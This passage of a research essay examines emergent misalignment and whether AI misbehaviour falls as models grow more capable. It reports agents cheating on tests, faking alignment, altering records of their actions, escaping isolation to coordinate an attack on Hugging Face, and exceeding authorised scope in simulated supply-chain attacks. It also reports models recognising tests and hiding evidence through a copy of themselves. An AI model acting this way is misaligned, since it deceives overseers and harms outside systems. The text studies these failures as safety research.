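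These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. In Betley and colleagues' procedure, another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the rate can change substantially when researchers re-score the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and it does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

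Nadaf, an independent researcher, could not reproduce the effect of the security-course explanation in the written answers of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. After training on the original flawed code, 1.8–5.2% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5–8.0% after training on the educational version. A more sensitive measurement of the first training step showed a small difference in the expected direction. The evidence that implied intent matters is therefore weaker for this model than for GPT-4o.

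### Characters learned from text

To find out what fine-tuning on bad data had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into separate features (2.1 million in this case). They selected 1,000 features whose activity had risen after the fine-tuning and strengthened each one to test its effect. The feature with the greatest influence responds to speech by morally questionable characters, so they call it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Several other influential features respond to sarcasm.

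Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character when it learns to predict text. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to write insecure code, so strengthening it makes the training answers more probable but also makes the model behave badly on other subjects. Some direct evidence for this comes from the reasoning models, whose written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona after training on bad answers.

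In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four openly available models. Strengthening a single feature caused as many as 62% of answers to be misaligned, and adjusting the features in misaligned models brought the rate of misaligned answers back close to its original level. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. So the material for the unwanted behaviour was in the same kind of text that teaches a model its useful skills.

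Very small changes to a model can bring out such a character. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes experiments in which Edward Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in models with only half a billion parameters, and also by training just a single rank-1 adapter. This adapter changes a table of parameters by adding the product of one column and one row of numbers, so for a 1,000 by 1,000 table, training sets 2,000 numbers instead of a million. Anna Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice shift their activity in a common direction. Adding this direction to a model's activity brings out misalignment, and removing it suppresses misalignment.

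Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before the model learns any bad advice. He gave Qwen2.5 the same text with two different instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful, and recorded how the model's activity differed. He did this for four subjects, including code and medicine. The differences occupied similar regions of the model's activity for all four. Their average overlap was 0.513, on a scale where identical regions score 1 and random regions would score about 0.0008.

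He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while blocking activity in this region. None of its answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7% without the block. Blocking a random region of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. When he added activity in the original region to a model that hadn't been trained on the bad advice, up to 45.4% of its answers became misaligned. The results come from a single model that had already been trained as an assistant, so it's unclear whether the structure came from general text or from that later training.

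### Why the change is broad

A model could learn to write insecure code and otherwise stay as it was. This narrow solution fits the training examples as well as a broad change of character does. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues trained models to misbehave only on the intended subject, but they had to penalise changes to the models' behaviour elsewhere. The general solution was more efficient and more stable than the narrow one.

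Owain Evans, whose team discovered emergent misalignment, discussed a possible reason for it with Zershaaneh Qureshi on the 80,000 Hours Podcast in mid-2026. An assistant that sabotages Python code but is otherwise honest and kind has a very odd personality, which hardly ever appears in text. A generally malicious character is much more familiar. Evans said that researchers still have no full explanation.

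The earlier description-length calculations show how strong this effect could be. Suppose that switching to a malicious character takes 15 bits, and that limiting the switch to coding questions takes another 20. The broad change then has 2²⁰, or about a million, times the weight of the narrow one as long as the training data contains only code.

This is a problem for the free-safeguards argument, in which a complexity penalty protects against added exceptions. Being malicious only when writing code is itself an added exception, so once the training data contains some bad behaviour, the same penalty helps spread it to other tasks.

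Training can still find a narrower solution if the data rules out the broad one. Evans described a set of recipes in which only the fish and seafood dishes contained undisclosed harmful ingredients. A model trained on the whole set gave normal answers to most questions. It suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when the question was about the maritime industry. The normal recipes stopped the misalignment from spreading to everything, but it still extended to anything connected with the sea.

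Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrow solutions by changing the training schedule. They found no strong cases in which a model fitted the bad data as well or better and also behaved better on other subjects. This is consistent with the broad solution being easier to reach, although another method might find the narrow one easily.

### From cheating on tests to sabotage

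Developers rarely train a model on malicious answers deliberately, but they may reward cheating by accident. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that learned reward hacking in real coding environments from the company's training process. These models then reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned. Evans described how one of them tried to sabotage safety research that the researchers were using it to help with.

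Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, found that models learned to cheat when only 1% of their fine-tuning examples showed reward hacking. Later reinforcement learning strengthened the habit and spread it beyond the original task. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* describes a study in which GPT-4.1 became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on examples of reward hacking, even though researchers had removed anything harmful from them.

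The effect varies between experiments. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it showed 0% misalignment on their main test, but it deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often. The "toxic persona" feature also became more active, so the test may have missed part of the change.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the spread from reward hacking to wider misalignment in Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so a correct solution would fail. The model could pass by stopping the program before the tests ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers. Misalignment rose only in the runs where the model learned to cheat. One of the misalignment tests gives the model a chance to gain influence at a trading firm by fabricating a human colleague's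 rule violation, which is very different from cheating on a programming problem.

These results partly support the premise that hostile behaviour needs a source of its own. Rewarding cheating is one such source, and training for honest work would not include it. But a source can be small and look harmless, yet produce behaviour that goes far beyond it. Developers who checked their training data only for hostile examples would miss such a source.

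### Evidence against a single shared source

In emergent misalignment, a model uses many of its ordinary abilities for bad ends. It needs the same knowledge of ships and insurance to suggest a cargo theft as it does to help an honest shipping company. But the features that determine which character it adopts may be separate from those abilities. If they are, the premise that intended and unintended behaviour share a source holds for the model's skills but not for its aims.

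Nadaf's experiments give some support to this distinction. The region he blocked overlapped considerably with the direction that represents the model's normal role as an assistant, so he repeated the experiment and blocked only the part independent of that direction. The model then gave no misaligned answers, and their average alignment score was 92.4, compared with 34.0 without the block. Misalignment in this model therefore doesn't seem to depend on the direction that represents its assistant role.

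Different kinds of unwanted behaviour may also have different sources. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar separation. Fine-tuning a Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The researchers then used two versions of activation steering to shift the model's internal activations in a direction associated with honesty. Its score on an honesty test rose above that of the original model, but 24.2% and 20.8% of its answers were still misaligned, which suggests that dishonesty was only part of the problem.

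Researchers have also deliberately trained models to misbehave when a trigger appears, which shows that training can add exceptions to a model's normal behaviour and that these can persist through later safety training. Such a model still needs its ordinary skills to carry out the bad behaviour. The clearest evidence against a shared source would be harmful behaviour that depended on parts of a network that researchers could delete without affecting any useful ability.

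### What removal costs

Emergent misalignment often seems easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code. The rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training on a similar number of examples of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, but that model was still more likely to write insecure code, so the training had not fully removed the narrow habit that started the broad misalignment.

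Attempts to remove broad misalignment may only hide it, so that it still appears on certain prompts. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Evans's team tried adding good data, fine-tuning on good data afterwards, and giving the model an innocent explanation for the bad behaviour during training. The models then looked almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but the misalignment often returned when a question resembled the original training data.

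Blocking features can also remove too much. In Nadaf's main experiment, the block that eliminated broad misalignment also eliminated the bad advice the model was supposed to learn, reducing the score for learning it from 0.902 to zero. Because the same kind of judgement measured both, this doesn't prove that the model had lost an ability. A second method, which limited where training could change the parameters, gives clearer evidence of a lost ability. It slightly reduced broad misalignment, but a measure of the model's ability to portray a malicious character on request fell from 9.31 to 3.50. A novelist or someone training a model to recognise manipulation might want that ability.

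Nadaf had less success once the model was misaligned. Blocking the region while the model answered questions removed only about 36% of the misalignment, and three attempts to edit its parameters failed. He also describes how other researchers pushed a smaller model away from the malicious character during training, which raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They suggested that training had compensated for the push.

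A persona vector is the difference between a model's internal activity when it shows a trait, such as sycophancy, and when it doesn't. Adding the vector to the model's activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues found that subtracting the vectors for unwanted traits after training reduced those traits but also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They got better results by adding the vectors during training and removing them afterwards. The vectors already supplied the traits during training, so the model learned less of them from the data, and it lost little general ability.

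#### Changing what the behaviour implies

Inoculation prompting leaves the unwanted behaviour in the training data and changes what it implies about the model. A model learning to cheat on tests, for example, is told that cheating is acceptable in this case. A model that cheats is then following instructions, so training is less likely to strengthen a malicious character. MacDiarmid and colleagues found this the most reliable method they tried for preventing wider misalignment.

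Jose and Stastny obtained the same result with Llama 3.3. Their inoculated models still learned to cheat, but were about as well aligned as models that had never learned to. A model can therefore learn to cheat without developing the wider misalignment that usually came with it. Golechha and colleagues also attempted a replication, but found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested.

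Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model in advance that cheating was harmless. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model appeared to accept this view and defended it even when challenged. But when it later learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had not been trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

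They suggest that such documents create new associations more easily than they replace old ones. When they used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical views, models that learned to cheat did adopt those views. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that documents can shape what a model learns from later fine-tuning. The documents that failed would have had to replace an association between cheating and bad character that the model had presumably learned from a great deal of human writing.

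#### Filtering the text a model learns from

Developers could instead remove unwanted material before a model learns from it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues did this for knowledge related to biological weapons. Models trained on the filtered text resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training meant to teach them the missing knowledge, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a question.

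Character is harder to filter out of training data than specialised knowledge. Vetter and colleagues' results suggest that models learn about malice partly from stories about villains, and a model that never read such stories might understand people less well. Evans's team also produced a misaligned model by fine-tuning it on 90 facts, such as a favourite composer, that together fitted Adolf Hitler. Each fact was harmless, so a filter that examined them one at a time would have passed them all. The model began to call itself Hitler and to express his political views, although the training data contained no politics.

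In another of the team's experiments, a model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, even though the researchers had removed references to owls. The effect was strongest when both models came from the same original model. Unwanted traits might therefore pass from one model to another through data that looks meaningless to people.

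#### Automated attempts at removal

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report the widest set of removal experiments in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to search for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small open models. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy, hallucination, power seeking, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and most of their methods used the small model's own outputs.

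Each kind of behaviour had three to five tests. For each test, the researchers calculated

*share of the gap closed = (new score − original score)/(1 − original score)*

and then took the geometric mean. If a method closed 50% of the gap on two tests but only 2% on a third, its overall result would be the cube root of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02, or about 17%, although the ordinary average is 34%. A method that failed to improve on any one of the tests scored zero.

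The best methods reduced all ten kinds of behaviour. The improvement carried over to a test that the agents had not used and to models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations with an automated auditor, the new models did better than the originals in almost every case.

The accepted methods largely preserved general ability, but partly because the researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. On a 1,000-question test with a score near 60%, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way, so a rule like this could miss a two-point loss. The rejected methods also show that removing a behaviour can reduce general ability. Experienced human researchers proposed methods for seven of the ten behaviours, but for three of those seven, no proposal both passed the ability checks and improved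 on every safety test. However, they had only one attempt each, while the agents could try many times.

In a further experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 training examples to raise the alignment score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65%, close to the released version's 72%. The score covered only the same ten behaviours.

These experiments count against the strong claim that unwanted behaviour is inseparable from useful behaviour. Developers can substantially reduce many known failures while preserving most of the abilities they measure. But Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they warn that their methods may harm abilities they didn't measure. Their approach also needs a test for each failure, so it offers little help with failures nobody has noticed.

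## Whether unintended behaviour declines as models become more capable

If the free-safeguards argument is right, failures should become rarer as models grow more capable, including failures nobody has learned to test for. Checking this means tracking three quantities: how often a model makes plain errors, how often it competently does something unwanted, and how much harm each unwanted act can do. These can move in different directions. If a new model does unwanted things half as often but each one does ten times as much damage, the expected harm per task is five times as high.

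Newer models make fewer plain errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in conversations where users had reported a factual mistake. On HealthBench Professional, a test of how well models help clinicians, scores rose from 51.8 for GPT-5.5 to 60.5 for Sol and 64.7 for Astra. Most people on both sides of the debate would have expected this. They disagree about unwanted acts that models carry out competently, and the evidence on those is mixed.

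### Cheating in tests

Sol cheated in tests that METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, ran to measure Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR says a model cheats if it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. It cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software.

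The time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts. Counting them as failures, as METR usually does, gives an estimate of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, but with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. METR considers none of these figures robust. This makes it hard to relate capability to unwanted behaviour, since the choice of how to score that behaviour changes the capability estimate here by a factor of more than 20.

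The UK government's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests and found that every model it checked attempted to cheat without being prompted to. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and its Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

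With 475 runs, GPT-5.4's rate is uncertain by about three percentage points either way, so the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating. These results support neither the prediction that more capable models behave better nor the prediction that they behave worse. The results also depend heavily on the test. Sol had the highest rate METR had seen, but in AISI's test its rate fell between those of its two predecessors.

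### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigated at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings.

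OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents running on several models, including Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. It meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 later joined the attack. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had received an impossible task, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit turned out not to be exploitable.

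Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate correct answers without doing the tasks. But they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer, so they put most of their effort into fooling the scorer or altering the record of their own actions. The attack grew out of this work. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

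The investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say the text notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They inferred the motive from what the agents under investigation wrote in their reasoning and messages.

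The agents seem to have used ordinary trained skills very effectively to pursue the wrong goal. Developers want agents to persist after a failure, test ideas and divide up a large job. But these agents behaved as though their aim was to pass. An agent that cared about the task would have reported that it was impossible. They may have learned this aim in training, where passing and doing the task usually coincide. The attempts to alter records also fit this description, because the agents thought that an honest record would make them fail.

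Some agents took part in experiments that risked failing their own task, in order to gather information for the group. An agent aiming only for its own passing score would have had no reason to do this, unless it already expected to fail without help or thought the group's results would help it. So the agents may have had a broader aim than a single score, or they may have picked up the group's aim from one another's messages.

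According to IT Brief UK, AISI said that an agent carried out an unsanctioned attack because it persistently pursued its assigned objective. OpenAI similarly attributes most misbehaviour in coding work to eagerness to finish the task, combined with an assumption that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. These explanations do not require a separate hostile motive, but they also do not explain why training produced so much persistence and so little restraint. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs that rewarded it. If the free-safeguards argument is right, they should find such runs, and removing them should remove the behaviour.

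### Behaviour that improved between generations

The next model, Astra, gives some support to that implication. OpenAI changed Astra's training at many points, from the initial training text to the grading of its behaviour in reinforcement learning. It then compared Astra with Sol on the same tests, mostly without the safeguards used in normal deployment.

| Unwanted behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
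|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round an automated reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Looking for a way past a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking an off-limits decoy during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Following improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Causing an unwanted outcome in workplace software | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Receiving a serious flag in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |
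| Falsifying data labels | 36% | 0.17% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra had finished training, so Astra could not have trained on them. OpenAI designed the decoy test after the Hugging Face attack and did not create training tasks to match it, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra is also better at hacking than the other model, and it solved 1.3% of the decoy test's very hard tasks legitimately. If hacking skill always came with a habit of attacking off-limits systems, that habit should not have disappeared from this test while the skill improved.

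The coding comparison is closest to ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents, replayed the conversations, and had each model produce the final turn with simulated tools. A monitor flagged any action that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Sol received 73 flags and Astra 34. If the two models were equally likely to be flagged, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. However, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for login credentials. In one serious case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read messages.

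The last row of the table comes from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. When the instructions explained that false labels would harm welfare, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs.

Targeted training has reduced unwanted behaviour within a single model. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment on covert actions, which they defined as a model secretly breaking a rule or withholding information that matters to the task. They trained two OpenAI models to reason about written principles against such actions before doing anything else. Across a wide range of tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. An increase in general capability cannot explain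 the fall, because the experiment compared the same models before and after this training.

### Attacks that nobody requested

However, AISI announced in September 2026 that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software that the target relies on. In each run, AISI gave the model a hard cybersecurity problem on which earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the results of its actions, so no real system was at risk. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks.

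Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. OpenAI's system card gives a lower rate for Astra, 12% (60 of 499 runs), possibly because the two figures cover different runs or different acts.

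When AISI ruled out the internet more explicitly, the count fell from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500. In the runs that AISI examined for this, Astra always considered what was in scope, but it often attacked internet targets anyway. It frequently asked for permission, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did, but it sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval. In some of those cases, it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

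This is a problem for the view that a capable system will understand what people want and act on it. Astra raised the right question but often answered it in its own favour. A defender of that view could reply that Astra may have recognised that it was in a simulation and concluded that nobody would be hurt. AISI accepts that this is possible and would make its results much weaker evidence about real situations. But it notes that other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their scope.

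The rise from 0% to 29.2% also reflects both how often models attempt the attack and how often they succeed, because a run counts only if the model completes the attack. In a hypothetical example, Sol and Astra both attempt an attack in 30% of runs, but Sol succeeds in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%. Sol would then complete attacks in about 6% of runs and Astra in about 29%. However, AISI found more unsanctioned activity of several kinds in Astra, which makes it less likely that ability explains the whole difference.

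If press reports are right, OpenAI's next model still had this problem, even though the company had been working hard on it. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico, in *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, linked the decision to the risk that existing protections would not stop unsanctioned attacks by future models.

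### Why the trends are hard to interpret

According to the free-safeguards argument, good behaviour comes from capability. But OpenAI trained Astra specifically to behave better, and that training could account for all of the improvements in the table. A fair test would compare models that differ in capability but have had the same safety training.

OpenAI tested three versions of GPT-5.6, called Luna, Terra and Sol. They scored 55.7, 57.7 and 60.5 respectively on HealthBench Professional, so Sol appears to be the most capable. In the workplace tests, the rates of unwanted outcomes were 19.7% for Luna, 13.5% for Terra and 18.8% for Sol, and Sol made unauthorised transactions most often. When OpenAI added instructions about when to ask for the user's approval, all three rates fell by more than half, but Sol's was then the highest, at 8.0%. There is no sign in these results that greater capability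 alone improves behaviour, but three models are too few to establish a trend, and their training may have differed in ways that affected the results.

Newer models also have more opportunities to do harm, because developers give them more tools and let them work unsupervised for longer. AISI ran a cybersecurity test 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and Sol took the other two. AISI had given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, and OpenAI points out that nobody had explicitly told them how they could and could not use it. Without internet access, the agents could not have taken these actions, whatever their dispositions.

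A model that misbehaves less often can still produce more incidents in total if people use it more. In simulated coding work, Astra's rate of serious flags was a little under half of Sol's. If people gave Astra three times as many tasks as Sol, it would produce about 40% more serious incidents.

#### Models that recognise tests

A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test can appear to improve just by getting better at recognising tests. Suppose it misbehaves in 20% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and in none when it does. If it recognises 30% of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 14%. If its successor recognises 80%, the measured rate falls to 4%, although it behaves no better outside tests.

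In the simulated coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI found that Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags in the tasks where neither model showed such awareness, so openly expressed suspicion does not explain the improvement. Apollo Research found much higher rates of test awareness in its own tests, up to 50.6% when Astra reasoned for longest. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

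These checks detect only suspicions that a model writes down. OpenAI found that Astra can do more without written reasoning than earlier models, has more control over what it writes in its reasoning, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Astra could therefore be recognising tests without mentioning it, though OpenAI's results do not show that it does. This possibility matters because the 2025 experiment on covert actions produced evidence that awareness of a test itself made the models less likely to act covertly.

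Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models acted against real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A model that treats everything as a simulation may do real damage when it is mistaken, so harmful behaviour in a simulation does not always overstate the danger in real use.

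Sol's faults were fairly obvious, and METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported them. If later models showed far fewer visible faults, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to evade detection. METR mentions incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. This caution is reasonable, but it makes progress hard to demonstrate, since both high and low rates of misbehaviour can then count as bad signs. To show progress, researchers would need evidence from inside the models, or from situations that the models could not distinguish from ordinary use.

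#### Incidents that nobody noticed

Counts of real incidents are even harder to compare over time, because they include only what someone noticed. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools, which should reveal more incidents even if the model misbehaves less. A cluster of reports in 2026 could therefore partly reflect closer monitoring.

Anthropic checked for missed cases by scanning its records for signs of internet access and having Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This makes it less likely that many similar break-ins went unnoticed at Anthropic, but the scan would not find other kinds of misbehaviour, and the reviewer was itself a Claude model.

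### What a single act can do

The harm that one act could do has risen more clearly than any rate of misbehaviour. AISI built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Sol failed in every attempt to take control of the target systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that Sol's successors did better, with GPT-6 Astra succeeding in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The median successful run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, and cost $168 and took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra.

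The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

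AISI had told the models to attack, so their success was not unintended behaviour, but a model could use the same skills in an attack nobody had requested. A model that attempted such attacks less often could still do more harm if it succeeded more often. For example, if Sol tried to break into a network like this in 10% of its runs and always failed, while Astra tried in only 1% and always succeeded, Astra would take control in 10 of every 1,000 runs and Sol in none.

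OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before AISI published these results in early December 2026, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards against high-risk cybersecurity requests. Such safeguards can limit what the model does even if its tendencies have not changed. Zero Energy measured whether GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out an assigned attack, not how often it would start one on its own.
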